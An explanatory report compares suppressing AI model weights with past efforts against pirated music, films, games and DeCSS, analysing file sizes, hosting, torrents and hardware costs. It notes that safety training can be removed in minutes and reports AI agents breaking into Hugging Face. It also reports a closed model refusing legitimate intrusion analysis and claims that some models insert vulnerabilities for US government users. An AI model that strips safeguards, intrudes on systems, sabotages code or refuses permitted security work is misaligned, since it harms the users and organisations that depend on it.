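# How Hard AI Model Weights Are to Suppress, Compared with Pirated Media and Code

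## What model weights are and what suppressing them can mean

Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns during training. Developers store them in files, and anyone with a copy can run the system, change it and pass it on. Some developers keep the files private and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Governments and companies sometimes want a model out of circulation, perhaps because it helps people break into computers, comes from a rival country, or uses someone else's property. The music, film and software industries spent decades trying to suppress files that anyone could copy. Weights are also files that anyone can copy, but the largest are far bigger than any song or film, and they do nothing until someone loads them onto a computer powerful enough to run them.

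### From training to a file on a disk

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Software turns the text so far into lists of numbers, combines those lists with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for every token that could come next. It then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights stay the same for every request.

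Training is the search for good values for the weights. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, runs the model on real text and compares its scores with the token that came next. For each weight, an algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given the right token a better score, then moves the weight a little in that direction. Large developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open models that the weights encode what the model has learned, though the network's design and the training data also affect performance. Anyone who wants to use the weights file also needs a description of that design, which is tiny by comparison and which developers normally publish with the weights.

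Running a trained model is called inference, and each use costs far less than training did. Training has also been getting more expensive. NTIA cited a think-tank estimate that the cost of training leading models was doubling about every ten months. People who download the weights pay none of that cost. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". That compute can be substantial. Scientific American reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

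A weight file is also harder to examine than a film. A court can watch a film and see what it is, but someone has to run a model to learn what it does. Chris McGuire, a specialist in technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that it is virtually impossible to predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights.

### What the person who downloads it gets

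Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of new data, can teach it a new language or task. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. Other methods delete weights or merge several models into one. NTIA found that making such derivatives typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new model from scratch. The same techniques can remove safety training. MacCarthy (2026), who wants governments to regulate open models, acknowledges in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that removing their safeguards sometimes takes only minutes.

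Once weights are published, the developer can no longer control or see what happens to them. A closed model can still be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world. Published weights cannot be disabled this way. A hub, meaning a website such as Hugging Face that hosts weights for download, can take a model down, but people who already have it can go on sharing it by other routes. The French company Mistral AI first released the weights of its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent instead of a hub. BitTorrent is a system in which users pass pieces of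 a file directly to one another, and NTIA describes it as built specifically to escape control by any single party.

Holders can also run the model on their own or rented machines, so no outside model provider can see or refuse their questions. Hospitals and banks value this for confidentiality. Hugging Face needed it in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the company first asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion data, but the model refused because its guardrails treated the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then got the analysis done by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Any plan to suppress weights has to account for serious users like these, who have reasons to keep their copies.

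Someone who has a model's weights does not get the means to make the model again. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones on this basis. In an open-weight release, the developer provides the finished weights but keeps the materials used to produce them. In this respect weights resemble ordinary media, since someone who loses their last copy of a song cannot re-record it either.

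### The files people have tried to suppress before

This report compares model weights with four older kinds of contraband. MP3 files are recordings compressed to make them easy to send. Film rips are films copied from a disc or broadcast. Cracked games are games with the copy protection removed. The fourth kind is small forbidden programs. The best known is DeCSS, code from 1999 that unscrambled DVDs.

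*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, covers all of these. It begins with friends who passed one another cassettes and floppy disks. That network could handle the files of the time, but a copy could take weeks to arrive and nobody could search the network. By 1998 websites with large MP3 collections had solved both problems. They were easy to close because the universities, companies and internet providers that hosted them gave in to lawyers' letters. Napster, which opened in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of who had what, and the index became the legal target. Its successor Gnutella had no central index or server.

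Software and films fared differently from music. Biddle and colleagues noted that people had broken every copy-protection system for software then in use. DeCSS spread on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop tools like it. Films spread more slowly because the files were large for the connections of the day, though anyone with a video-capture card costing about $100 could record them. Only someone very determined or very short of money would download a film that a shop rented out for a few dollars.

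### The darknet argument

The Microsoft engineers used "darknet" to mean every network and technique for sharing digital files without permission. The word now usually refers to hidden websites. The engineers' argument rests on three assumptions. First, some users will get any widely distributed file in a form they can copy, because a few experts will always defeat the copy protection or get the file before it is added. Second, people will copy a file when it is possible and interesting to do so. Third, fast connections link these people.

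Together, these mean that protection has to fail only once. After one expert breaks the protection on one copy, everyone else can get the file without any skill. The strength of the protection then matters less than how well the network distributes files. Biddle and colleagues reason that even sophisticated protection would be worthless if the network passed files instantly to everyone who wanted them. If users lived in small groups cut off from one another, even weak protection would work well, since a break in one group would not help the next. Real networks fall between these extremes, and the engineers thought the useful research would measure how fast files spread.

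The engineers also list what a darknet needs to work: a way to put files in, a way to carry them, widespread devices that can play them, a way to find them, and storage that keeps them over time. People who fight a darknet mostly try to remove one of these. Legal action had worked best against search. The engineers expected the rest to grow stronger as computers improved, so they predicted that courts might shut down the global index but that friends would keep copying files for one another.

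How much of this applies to AI models depends on the assumption. The assumption that files will leak easily holds for open-weight models, because the developer has deliberately released the file and there is no protection to crack. It does not apply to closed models. It covers files that go out to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and Biddle and colleagues expressly exclude military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold. A stolen closed model begins as such a secret and becomes a darknet file only when someone posts it.

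The assumption that users have fast connections is what makes copying easy, and whether a connection is fast depends on the size of the file. In 2002, a telephone modem was tolerable for songs but impractical for films, so the same users, equally willing to share, traded many songs and few films.

The word "possible" includes an unstated condition, that people can play the file anywhere. A person copies a song because any computer can play it, and the engineers could take this for granted, listing "ubiquitous rendering devices" as infrastructure that already existed. No equivalent exists for the largest AI models. McGuire told Froman that Kimi K3, although free to download, is too big for an ordinary laptop or desktop and has to run on specialised chips, nearly all of them American-designed and hosted in the cloud. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) includes the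 same condition in its definition of open weights, which let anyone "with access to the needed computing power" use the model as they please. A small model that runs on a laptop meets the condition as easily as an MP3 does, so the darknet argument applies to it almost unchanged.

The engineers also observed that companies are much easier to police than individuals. A business has managers, assets and a fear of lawsuits, so it will remove pirated files from its network when someone complains. The engineers concluded that sellers to corporations had less to fear from the darknet than sellers to the public. NTIA similarly concluded that large or heavily used AI models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests and other legal tools work better.

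### Three aims of suppression

Whether a government can suppress a model depends on which of three aims it has, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

*Eliminating copies* means that nobody, or nobody outside a few authorised places, still has the weights. The enforcer would have to find every holder, and there is no list of holders. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that because people can run open models on any infrastructure with enough power, no central source shows how far they have spread; researchers rely instead on download counts and the number of published derivatives. A site's download count does not show who still has the file or whom they gave it to. NTIA calls it difficult to "un-release" weights and advises that restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely available. US law is also an obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how courts'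 protection of code as speech hinders restrictions, and how the January 2025 export rule exempted published weights.

*Limiting easy access for ordinary people* is a less demanding goal. Copies may survive, but a person of average skill and patience does not come across them. An enforcer achieves this by removing the model from hubs, app stores and search results. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told NTIA that anything posted on the internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available only through platforms that help people discover it. The action against Napster is an example of limiting easy access, since many of its users lost their supply even though the songs stayed on other people's hard disks. When a model is too large for home computers, ordinary people can use it only through someone else's website or app, so removing the hosts also removes most of the public's access.

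*Limiting open use by firms and online services* requires only that businesses stop running the model, selling access to it or building it into products. The enforcer deals with organisations that have addresses and licences, and mostly doesn't need to search for hidden copies. The American proposals of 2026 were largely of this kind. The Week's *AI* reported that officials had considered an order under which US firms could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and took liability for breaches, and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models.

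McGuire's proposal, as he described it to Froman, would restrict the use of Chinese AI models without jailing individuals who download and use them. Regulations would bar American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies through those companies' own online services, and bar American cloud providers from hosting the models. Export controls would prohibit using American AI chips to run the models anywhere in the world. The two measures aimed at American companies look enforceable with ordinary tools. The chip restriction would be harder to enforce, because somebody would have to know which model a chip in another country was running.

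### Arguments about whether a ban works

Much of the disagreement over bans comes from people having different aims in mind. Tony Peng, who reports on Chinese AI, says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy quotes Peng but disagrees, arguing that a bad actor would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law applies to all of these.

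Peng and MacCarthy disagree less than they seem to. Peng grants that a ban would bind law-abiding firms, but he sees this as the policy's drawback, while MacCarthy sees it as a good part of the point. A coalition of about 200 smaller technology companies made Peng's argument in a letter to the administration, quoted in The Week, claiming that restrictions "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American startups. Restrictions would weaken startups only if startups obeyed them, so the companies are in effect predicting that a ban would limit open use even though it wouldn't eliminate copies.

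MacCarthy's reply overreaches in one place. People can get weights already in circulation without Hugging Face, as the BitTorrent release of Mixtral showed, and they can run a model that fits on a desktop computer without Amazon. His argument is stronger for the largest models, which few people can run without the cloud. He acknowledges that the main gap is facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes cooperation with China and other states, modelled on joint police work against child abuse networks and online fraud. Khawam similarly holds that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

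MacCarthy responds to the objection that only criminals would then have the models by arguing that people say the same about guns, and that gun laws have improved public safety anyway. Whether the comparison holds depends on the harm in question. Suppose a ban would cut the number of people using a model from 100,000 to 1,000. If the worry is that businesses are filling their software with insecure code, the ban has removed about 99 per cent of the problem. If the worry is that one person will use the model to make a pathogen, the ban has done much less, because the remaining 1,000 are the most determined users and probably include that person. MacCarthy raises a case of this second kind, in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered.

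The same distinction explains why two people who both worry about Chinese AI can reach opposite conclusions. McGuire fears that Chinese models will write the code American firms depend on, and he says there is evidence that they insert more vulnerabilities when the user appears to be a US government employee. Limiting open use addresses that fear, and he expects his package to remove the vast majority of the risk. Amodei, in Anthropic's statement, says that protectionist bans on use by American companies would not address his most serious national security concerns. Such bans would not stop an attacker in another country who has a copy of a model and the machines to run it.

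For a given model, then, a person has to settle on the aim and then work through these questions:

1. How big is the file, and what does a copy cost in time and money?
2. What hardware does the model need, and who has it?
3. How far can compression reduce the file and the hardware?
4. Can someone copy the model's abilities without ever holding the file?
5. Could an enforcer recognise a copy after someone has modified it?
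6. Who else could supply a replacement?
7. How long will the model stay good enough to be worth suppressing?
8. Do the answers fit what happened in past leaks, withdrawals and shutdowns?

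## Measuring the file and the cost of copying it

The size of a weights file determines how long a copy takes, what it costs, and who can afford to hand out copies to strangers. Two numbers that developers usually publish are enough to estimate it: how many weights the model has, and how many bits each weight takes up. A byte is eight bits, so:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

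### Two models worked through

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and stores most of them at 4 bits each. The formula gives 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB). The files on Hugging Face total 1.56 TB.

The other 160 gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes) come from the way Moonshot stores the weights. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights sit in "experts", blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models at home, says that Moonshot keeps the experts' weights at 4 bits and everything else at 16. According to the model's published description, each token uses 16 of the 896 experts and 104 billion weights in total, so about 55 billion weights must be outside the experts and 2,745 billion inside them.

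- The 55 billion weights outside the experts take 110 GB at 16 bits.
- The experts take 1,373 GB at 4 bits.
- The 4-bit format also needs one extra byte for every 32 weights, to record their scale, which adds 86 GB.

The total is 1,569 GB, within one per cent of the real figure. The simple formula gave a result about 10 per cent too low, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

The formula can also be used to work out the number of bits per weight from the file size. In a discussion on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, one poster insisted that the files held 16-bit weights. Another replied that the files were too small for that. Dividing 1.56 TB by 2.8 trillion weights gives about 4.5 bits each, and the first poster conceded the point. At 16 bits, the model would fill about 5.6 TB. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the same figure for K3's successor,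 which has the same number of weights. Moonshot released the successor's weights in November 2026.

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen team, came out in August 2026. Its 27 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB. The hosting company FriendliAI lists a compressed version of 18.31 GB as 33 per cent of the original size, which implies that the original is about 55 GB.

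The files of the largest open models are growing, but more slowly than their weight counts. Kimi K2, Moonshot's flagship of July 2025, had a trillion weights in 958.52 GB, according to the programmer Willison (2025) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, or roughly 8 bits per weight. A year later, K3 had 2.8 times as many weights in a file about one and a half times as large, because Moonshot had halved the number of bits per weight.

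### Beside a song, a film and a game

Download time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. K3 is 12.48 trillion bits, which take 124,800 seconds, or about 35 hours, to download at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). That speed was roughly the worldwide median for fixed home connections in 2025, according to Ookla's speed tests. The American median was closer to 300 Mbit/s.

| File | Size | Basis for the size | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
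|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS, the DVD-unscrambling program | about 60 KB | the original Windows program | under 0.01 seconds |
| MP3 song | about 4 MB | four minutes at 128 kbit/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Blu-ray film | up to 50 GB | capacity of a two-layer disc | 67 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 GB | 27 billion weights at 16 bits | 72 minutes |
| Baldur's Gate 3, a large game | 150 GB | disk space in its system requirements | 3 hours 20 minutes |
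| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | file listing on Hugging Face | 35 hours |

The 27-billion-weight model is about the size of a film on disc and much smaller than the big games that millions of people download. It is no harder to share than files pirates share every day. K3 is ten times the size of a big game and about 30 times the size of a film on disc.

In 1999, a 4 MB song took about ten minutes to download over a 56 kbit/s telephone modem. A film compressed to fit on a 700 MB CD took about 28 hours, which put most people off. K3 takes a similar time today, 35 hours on a 100 Mbit/s line. Films became easy to pirate once connections improved, so this kind of barrier can be temporary. K3 takes under 12 hours at the American median speed, and about three and a half on a 1,000 Mbit/s fibre line.

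Storing the file is cheap. Large hard drives sold for around $20 per terabyte in 2025, so the space for K3 would cost about $31 at that price. Demand from data centres has since pushed drive prices up, but even at double the price the space would cost about $62, a tiny fraction of the price of the machine needed to run the model.

### Who pays to hand out a terabyte

Sharing a copy is harder than keeping one. Home connections usually upload much more slowly than they download. Someone who uploads at 20 Mbit/s needs a little over seven days to send K3 to one person, so one volunteer uploading nonstop could supply about 50 people a year. The same connection sends a song in under two seconds. Napster worked because any student with a modem could usefully supply songs to others, but very few people could do the same with K3 on their own.

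Companies can send files much faster, but they pay for the traffic. Large cloud providers have listed prices of roughly 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte sent from their servers. At those prices, one download of K3 costs the host between $78 and $140, and a thousand downloads cost around $100,000. Sending a song costs less than a twentieth of a cent. Big customers negotiate far lower rates, which favours big hosts over small ones. The developers of *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed version of the model, ask the public for donations because, they say, large models are expensive to host and storage on Hugging Face is "the main bottleneck".

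Most people who want a very large model go to a hub, which delivers the files at its own expense. Hugging Face splits K3 into 96 weight files, most of them about 17 GB, so a broken connection sets the user back minutes rather than a day. It also keeps copies on delivery servers in the United States and Europe. A pirate site would struggle to match this service. A hub that provides it is a company with an address, the kind of target that Biddle and colleagues found easiest to police.

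Larger files are also harder to hide. DeCSS was small enough to attach to an email, and programmers later wrote versions a few hundred characters long, which fit on a T-shirt. If someone hid files from a censor inside ordinary photographs that could each conceal 100 KB, DeCSS would need one photograph and K3 would need 15.6 million.

A person who downloads model weights openly is also exposed for longer than someone downloading a film. On BitTorrent, everyone sharing a file can see the others' internet addresses, and film companies have used those addresses to find people to sue. At 100 Mbit/s, someone downloading a 4 GB film appears on the network for about five minutes if they leave as soon as it finishes, while someone downloading K3 appears for a day and a half. An internet provider would also notice the volume, even if the traffic were encrypted. K3 alone exceeds the 1.2 TB a month that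 Comcast, one of the largest providers in the United States, long allowed many of its home customers. Volume alone is weak evidence, though, because a household that backs up its computers or downloads several games in a week can move as much data.

### How concentrated the hosting is

Hugging Face dominates the hosting of open models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wrote that the site had more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies. He was announcing Nvidia's agreement to buy it for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's exact share of the world's downloads is hard to establish because other hubs keep their own counts, but researchers use its numbers as a stand-in for the whole field. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks how widely people use different open models, draws mainly on Hugging Face's public data.

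The purchase has not closed, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) puts completion in the first half of 2027. After that, the leading designer of AI chips will own the leading source of AI models, and an American official who wanted to restrict a model could deal with one company over both the files and the hardware. Huang has promised that the hub will keep hosting models from every developer and will not require Nvidia chips, but that promise concerns business policy and would not protect a model against a legal order.

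Downloads are even more concentrated than hosting. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that its 200 most popular models, 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. By August the site had 2.96 million model pages, and theCUBE Research reports that about 44,000 of them (1.5 per cent) accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. An enforcer who wanted to limit easy access could therefore ignore nearly all the models on the site.

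But the models people download most are small. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. A billion weights at 16 bits take 2 GB, less than a film on DVD. The counts probably exaggerate the gap, since some software downloads a small model again every time it starts. Even so, the obstacles to copying a terabyte apply to only a small share of downloads. That share includes K3 and the other most capable open models, which worry governments most.

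K3's Hugging Face page links to Moonshot's presence on ModelScope, a hub that Alibaba runs in China. An American order to Hugging Face would not reach ModelScope, so foreign users could still download from there, though perhaps more slowly, unless their own governments blocked the site.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, reported that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but in July was hosting more than 6,500 whose labels indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards. A single well-known release of 1.56 TB is much easier to find and delete than thousands of small files under different names.

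### What volunteers can do without a hub

BitTorrent weakens the argument that large files need large hosts, because users pass pieces to one another and nobody has to upload a whole copy alone. Fifty volunteers who each upload at 20 Mbit/s can together send out a full copy of K3 every three and a half hours. Each user who stays connected after downloading adds upload capacity.

People can also find a file without a central index. A magnet link is a line of text, perhaps a hundred characters long, that contains a fingerprint of the file. The user's software sends a request with that fingerprint to other users' computers, which forward it until one can identify who has the file. The link is far smaller than DeCSS and fits in a text message, on a T-shirt, or in the photographs that could not carry K3.

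Mistral and Elon Musk's company xAI have both used this method, Mistral to release Mixtral and xAI to release Grok-1 in March 2024. Grok-1 has 314 billion weights at 8 bits each, or about 314 GB by the formula, which is twice the size of the game in the table. Both companies also put their files on Hugging Face, so neither release tested whether a torrent alone could serve the public.

Volunteers already store collections much larger than any model. Anna's Archive, a site that indexes pirated books and academic papers, distributes hundreds of terabytes of files as torrents and asks supporters to host as much as they have room for. In December 2025 it announced that it had copied about 86 million songs from Spotify, which take up about 300 TB. K3 would take up about 0.5% of that. Volunteers who store pirated files on this scale, unpaid and at some legal risk, could also store a model if they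 cared about it as much.

A volunteer who holds a hundredth of a library has thousands of complete books that anyone can read, but a hundredth of K3 is useless without the other 99 hundredths. This hardly affects preservation, because a group of volunteers can preserve a model as long as every piece survives on some of their disks. But each person who wants to run the model at home has to fetch all of it.

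Businesses can easily copy a file this large. K3's weights take about 21 minutes to transfer at 10,000 Mbit/s, an ordinary speed between data centres. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Once a model's weights are out, the size of the file does almost nothing to help a government stop firms from offering it.

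People can also copy the weights without using a network. A 2 TB portable drive fits in a pocket, and copying K3 onto one at 120 megabytes a second takes less than four hours. Two friends can share a drive, as Biddle and colleagues described people doing with floppy disks in the 1980s, and no internet provider or hub would see the transfer. This is a slow way to reach millions of people, but it makes it very hard to confirm that every copy is gone. Ten people in different countries, each with a drive that cost less than $100, could preserve K3 for years.

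## Estimating the hardware needed to run the model

Someone can keep a complete copy of Kimi K3 on a portable drive and still lack the hardware to run it. An MP3 player reads about 16 KB for each second of music, which any phone can manage. A computer running K3 has to read at least 52 GB of weights for each token it generates, more than the player reads in five weeks of continuous music.

### How memory limits speed

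For each token, the computer has to read the weights it needs for every layer from its memory before it can multiply them. Modern processors usually do this arithmetic faster than the memory can deliver the weights, so when a machine serves one person, the memory sets the pace. Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026) gives the rule, which works as an upper limit:

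tokens per second = memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. Featherless, a company that sells access to hosted models, applied the rule to a server whose ordinary memory reads 576 GB a second, which gives at most about 11 tokens a second (576 ÷ 52). According to 问舟, K3.1 Pro also uses about 104 billion weights per token, so the same limit applies to it.

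The limit of about 11 tokens a second is too high for the files as Moonshot published them. For every token, the machine has to read all 110 GB of 16-bit weights outside the experts, plus about 26 GB for the chosen experts. At 136 GB per token, the limit falls to about 4 tokens a second. Compressing the 16-bit weights would raise it back towards 11.

People read at roughly 5 tokens a second, so either speed would be bearable for a short answer. But K3 always writes out its reasoning first, which takes a lot of text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in 2025 that some reasoning models averaged 20,000 tokens per response. That would take half an hour at 11 tokens a second and about 80 minutes at 4.

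Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per pass through the weights, because a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 Nvidia data-centre chips. The gain would be smaller on a home machine, because each guessed token can need different experts, all of which still have to be read from slow memory.

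### Why all the weights have to be in memory

K3 uses less than 4 per cent of its weights for any one token, but Featherless explains that keeping only those in memory does not work. The model selects 16 of its 896 experts afresh for every token, and nobody can predict which ones it will need next. If a selected expert is on a disk, the calculation stops until it is loaded. The total number of weights therefore determines how much memory a machine needs, and the number used per token determines how fast it runs.

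The chips in AI data centres, called accelerators, have their own very fast memory. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB, so a standard server with eight of them holds 1,536 GB, just short of K3's 1,560 GB. vLLM therefore gives 16 B200s as the minimum. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, with 288 GB each, are enough, and so are eight of AMD's MI355Xs. Dell's page for K3 on Hugging Face lists only one compatible server, which uses B300s.

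A dense model reads all of its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model reads only part of them, so a dense model can be slow even on a machine with plenty of memory. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a dense model with 70 billion weights on an AMD desktop chip whose memory reads at most 256 GB a second. At 4 bits the weights take up about 38 GB. Dividing the memory speed by that size gives a limit of nearly 7 tokens a second, and the machine actually produces a few.

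### What the machines cost

The prices below are from 2026 and have been changing quickly. The last column assumes about 4 bits per weight and leaves some memory for the software and the text the model is working on.

| Set-up | Fast memory | Price | Largest model it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | $5,000 or more, plus a PC | about 40 billion weights |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop, smaller version | 64 GB | $4,999 | roughly 100 billion |
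| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop, larger version | 128 GB | $4,699 in February, more by October | roughly 200 billion |
| 16 of the larger DGX Sparks | 2 TB | about $100,000 | Kimi K3 |
| Two servers with eight H200 accelerators each | 2.3 TB | about $740,000 | Kimi K3 |
| 64 H200 accelerators | 9 TB | $2 million to $2.6 million for the chips alone | Kimi K3, for many users at once |

The $100,000 figure comes from a commenter on Moonshot AI's page for K3, who called 16 linked DGX Sparks the cheapest reasonable way to run the model at home. The commenter didn't itemise the figure, but it is plausible, because 16 machines at the February price cost about $75,000 and the buyer also needs fast networking equipment.

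The server prices come from Featherless, which sells an alternative to owning the hardware and so has a reason to make ownership look expensive, but vLLM's hardware requirements suggest machines of the same class. Moonshot recommends an even larger setup of 64 or more linked accelerators because inference is more efficient at that scale. One copy of the weights in memory can serve many users at once, so a company with steady demand can spread the cost of the machine across its users. Someone who runs K3 at home pays for the whole machine and leaves it idle most of the day.

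Some people try to run the model without accelerators. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes an older server with two AMD processors and 16 channels of DDR4 memory. At the usual top speed, those channels read about 410 GB a second, which allows 3 to 8 tokens a second, depending on how far the owner compresses the 16-bit weights. In the discussion on Moonshot's page, another poster guessed that four newer AMD server processors might reach 5 tokens a second for at least $10,000. That price looks low, because the machines would still need more than 1.5 TB of memory, which became much more expensive in 2026.

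### The memory shortage

AI data centres caused the price rise. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which earns manufacturers more than ordinary memory, so the three big manufacturers moved most of their production to it. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by a record 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and that analysts forecast a further 58 to 63 per cent rise in the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months.

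The machines best suited to running large models at home were affected most. In March, Apple stopped selling the Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, four of which could have held K3, and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000 (MacRumors, *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage*, 2026). Nvidia launched the DGX Spark with 128 GB at $3,999 and raised the price to $4,699 in February. In October, Kampman reported on a budget version with 64 GB at $4,999, which is $1,000 more than the original's launch price for half the memory (*Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, 2026).

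Gaming card prices rose too. In September, TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) put the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany at over €5,200, about two and a half times the list price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, reported in November that graphics card prices had risen 35 per cent in three months. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* mentions RTX 5090 prices of $9,000.

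Few analysts expect the memory chip shortage to end soon. *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn't dodge the memory chip* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Deutsche Bank forecast that supply will stay tight beyond 2028. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK hynix is one of the three largest memory manufacturers, said in June that the shortage would last through 2030. While it lasts, the shortage helps anyone who wants to keep large models off home computers, though no government planned it.

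### What one gaming card can do

A gaming card can run quite capable models, but not the largest. Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 40 billion weights. Of the card's 32 GB, about 7 GB goes to the model's working record of the text so far and 2 GB to software, which leaves 23 GB for weights at 0.54 bytes each. Epoch found that the best open models under that limit (28 billion weights for the previous generation of card) matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

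For example, Epoch's data show that in December 2024 OpenAI's o1 answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In July 2025, a model from LG with 32 billion weights scored 74 per cent. LG's model fits on one gaming graphics card, while o1 was available only through OpenAI.

The lag averaged 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 6.3 months on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the test scores suggest. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that warning, although small models were improving faster there than the frontier, gaining 125 points a year against 80.

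Epoch's limit of 40 billion weights also assumes a short text of about 8,000 tokens. With 20,000 tokens, the working record grows to about 16 GB, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights. However, Epoch counted only models that fit entirely on the card. People who accept slower answers can keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory, which would narrow the gap a little.

Epoch's data end in August 2025, when the card cost less than $2,500. Its price has at least doubled since, but developers have kept releasing models that fit in its memory. The compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B, for example, takes up 18 GB and leaves some memory free. The card can read 1,792 GB a second from memory, so its maximum speed under the rule is nearly 100 tokens a second, much faster than people read.

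An order against hosting companies would do little to stop people from using models of this size. Anyone with a suitable card can download the model once and then run it offline. The smallest models can run on an ordinary laptop without such a card.

### The comparison with console games

Pirated console games are a closer parallel to the largest models than songs or films. Anyone with a disc burner could copy games for the PlayStation of the 1990s, but the console played the copies only if its owner fitted a modchip, a small circuit that bypassed the copy check. Console makers and prosecutors therefore pursued the sellers of these devices as well as the sites that hosted the games. In 2020, American prosecutors charged three members of Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for playing pirated games on Nintendo's Switch and other consoles. A court sentenced one of them, Gary Bowser, to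 40 months in prison in 2022.

A modchip cost little and went into a console that millions of families already owned. The hardware for K3 costs about as much as a luxury car, so far fewer people can afford it. But that hardware is legal, and hospitals, universities and engineering firms buy the same machines for other work, so enforcers have no illicit device to seize at customs and no small group of sellers to prosecute. To stop people from running K3 on their own machines, a government would have to control the sale of general-purpose computers or find out what their owners run on them.

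Console makers also designed the hardware and could release new versions that closed the gap. Nvidia and AMD have a similar position in AI, but their hardware runs whatever software the owner installs. To check for forbidden models, a chip would have to recognise them, including modified copies.

### Renting instead of owning

Most people who want to use K3 will never buy the hardware to run it, because access to someone else's is cheap. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so a 20,000-token response costs 30 cents. Ollama is a popular program for running models at home, but iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* points out that the version of K3 that Ollama lists runs on Ollama's own servers and requires a paid subscription.

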